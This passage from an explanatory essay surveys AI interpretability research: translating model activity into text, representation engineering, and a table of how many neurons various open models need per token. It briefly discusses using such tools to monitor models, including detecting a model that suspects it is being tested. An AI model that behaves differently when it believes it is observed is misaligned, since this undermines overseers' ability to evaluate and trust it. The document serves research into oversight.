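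However, the descriptions can contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Training rewards a good reconstruction but doesn't require each sentence to be true. Wick's reconstructive explanations of expert systems had a similar weakness. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

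The change in priorities supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that a complete bottom-up account is too ambitious for now. It supports representation engineering less strongly. Like a top-down method, the translation method works with whole patterns of activity and everyday language, but nobody has to choose a concept in advance. It could therefore reveal that a robot's model suspects it is being tested, even if no technician had thought to write prompts about that.

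### How much carries over to another network

As with the explainers for military simulators, the procedure is easier to reuse than the content. The steps for patching neurons or contrasting prompts apply to many models, but the results hold only for the model studied. A direction for "blocked" is a list of numbers for a particular layer of one model and has no meaning in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method likewise needs a new pair of translators for each model.

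General findings about neurons might still hold across models. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. To see whether this was typical, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Seventeen were dense models, which use the whole network for every token. The other six were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts.

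| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues had tested needed 12% when the group counted a part that the original test had left out.

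In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to a narrow range of tokens in large part because the router sent them only similar ones. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

A model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function, so these numbers are consistent with Cammarata's estimate. But such a model is very different from a BDI agent, whose choice of route depends on one or two beliefs. Explaining one choice may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. The group credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

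All 23 are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the findings to apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, though nobody outside those companies can check. The blogger adds that the findings may stop applying once recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, become the norm.

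Cammarata's own work shows that a network's design can greatly affect how easy its neurons are to interpret. In the original version of the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. A technician who wants to know why the delivery robot's camera mistook a shadow for a barrier can borrow the methods, but can't assume that the neurons in the camera's network will be as readable as those in another network.
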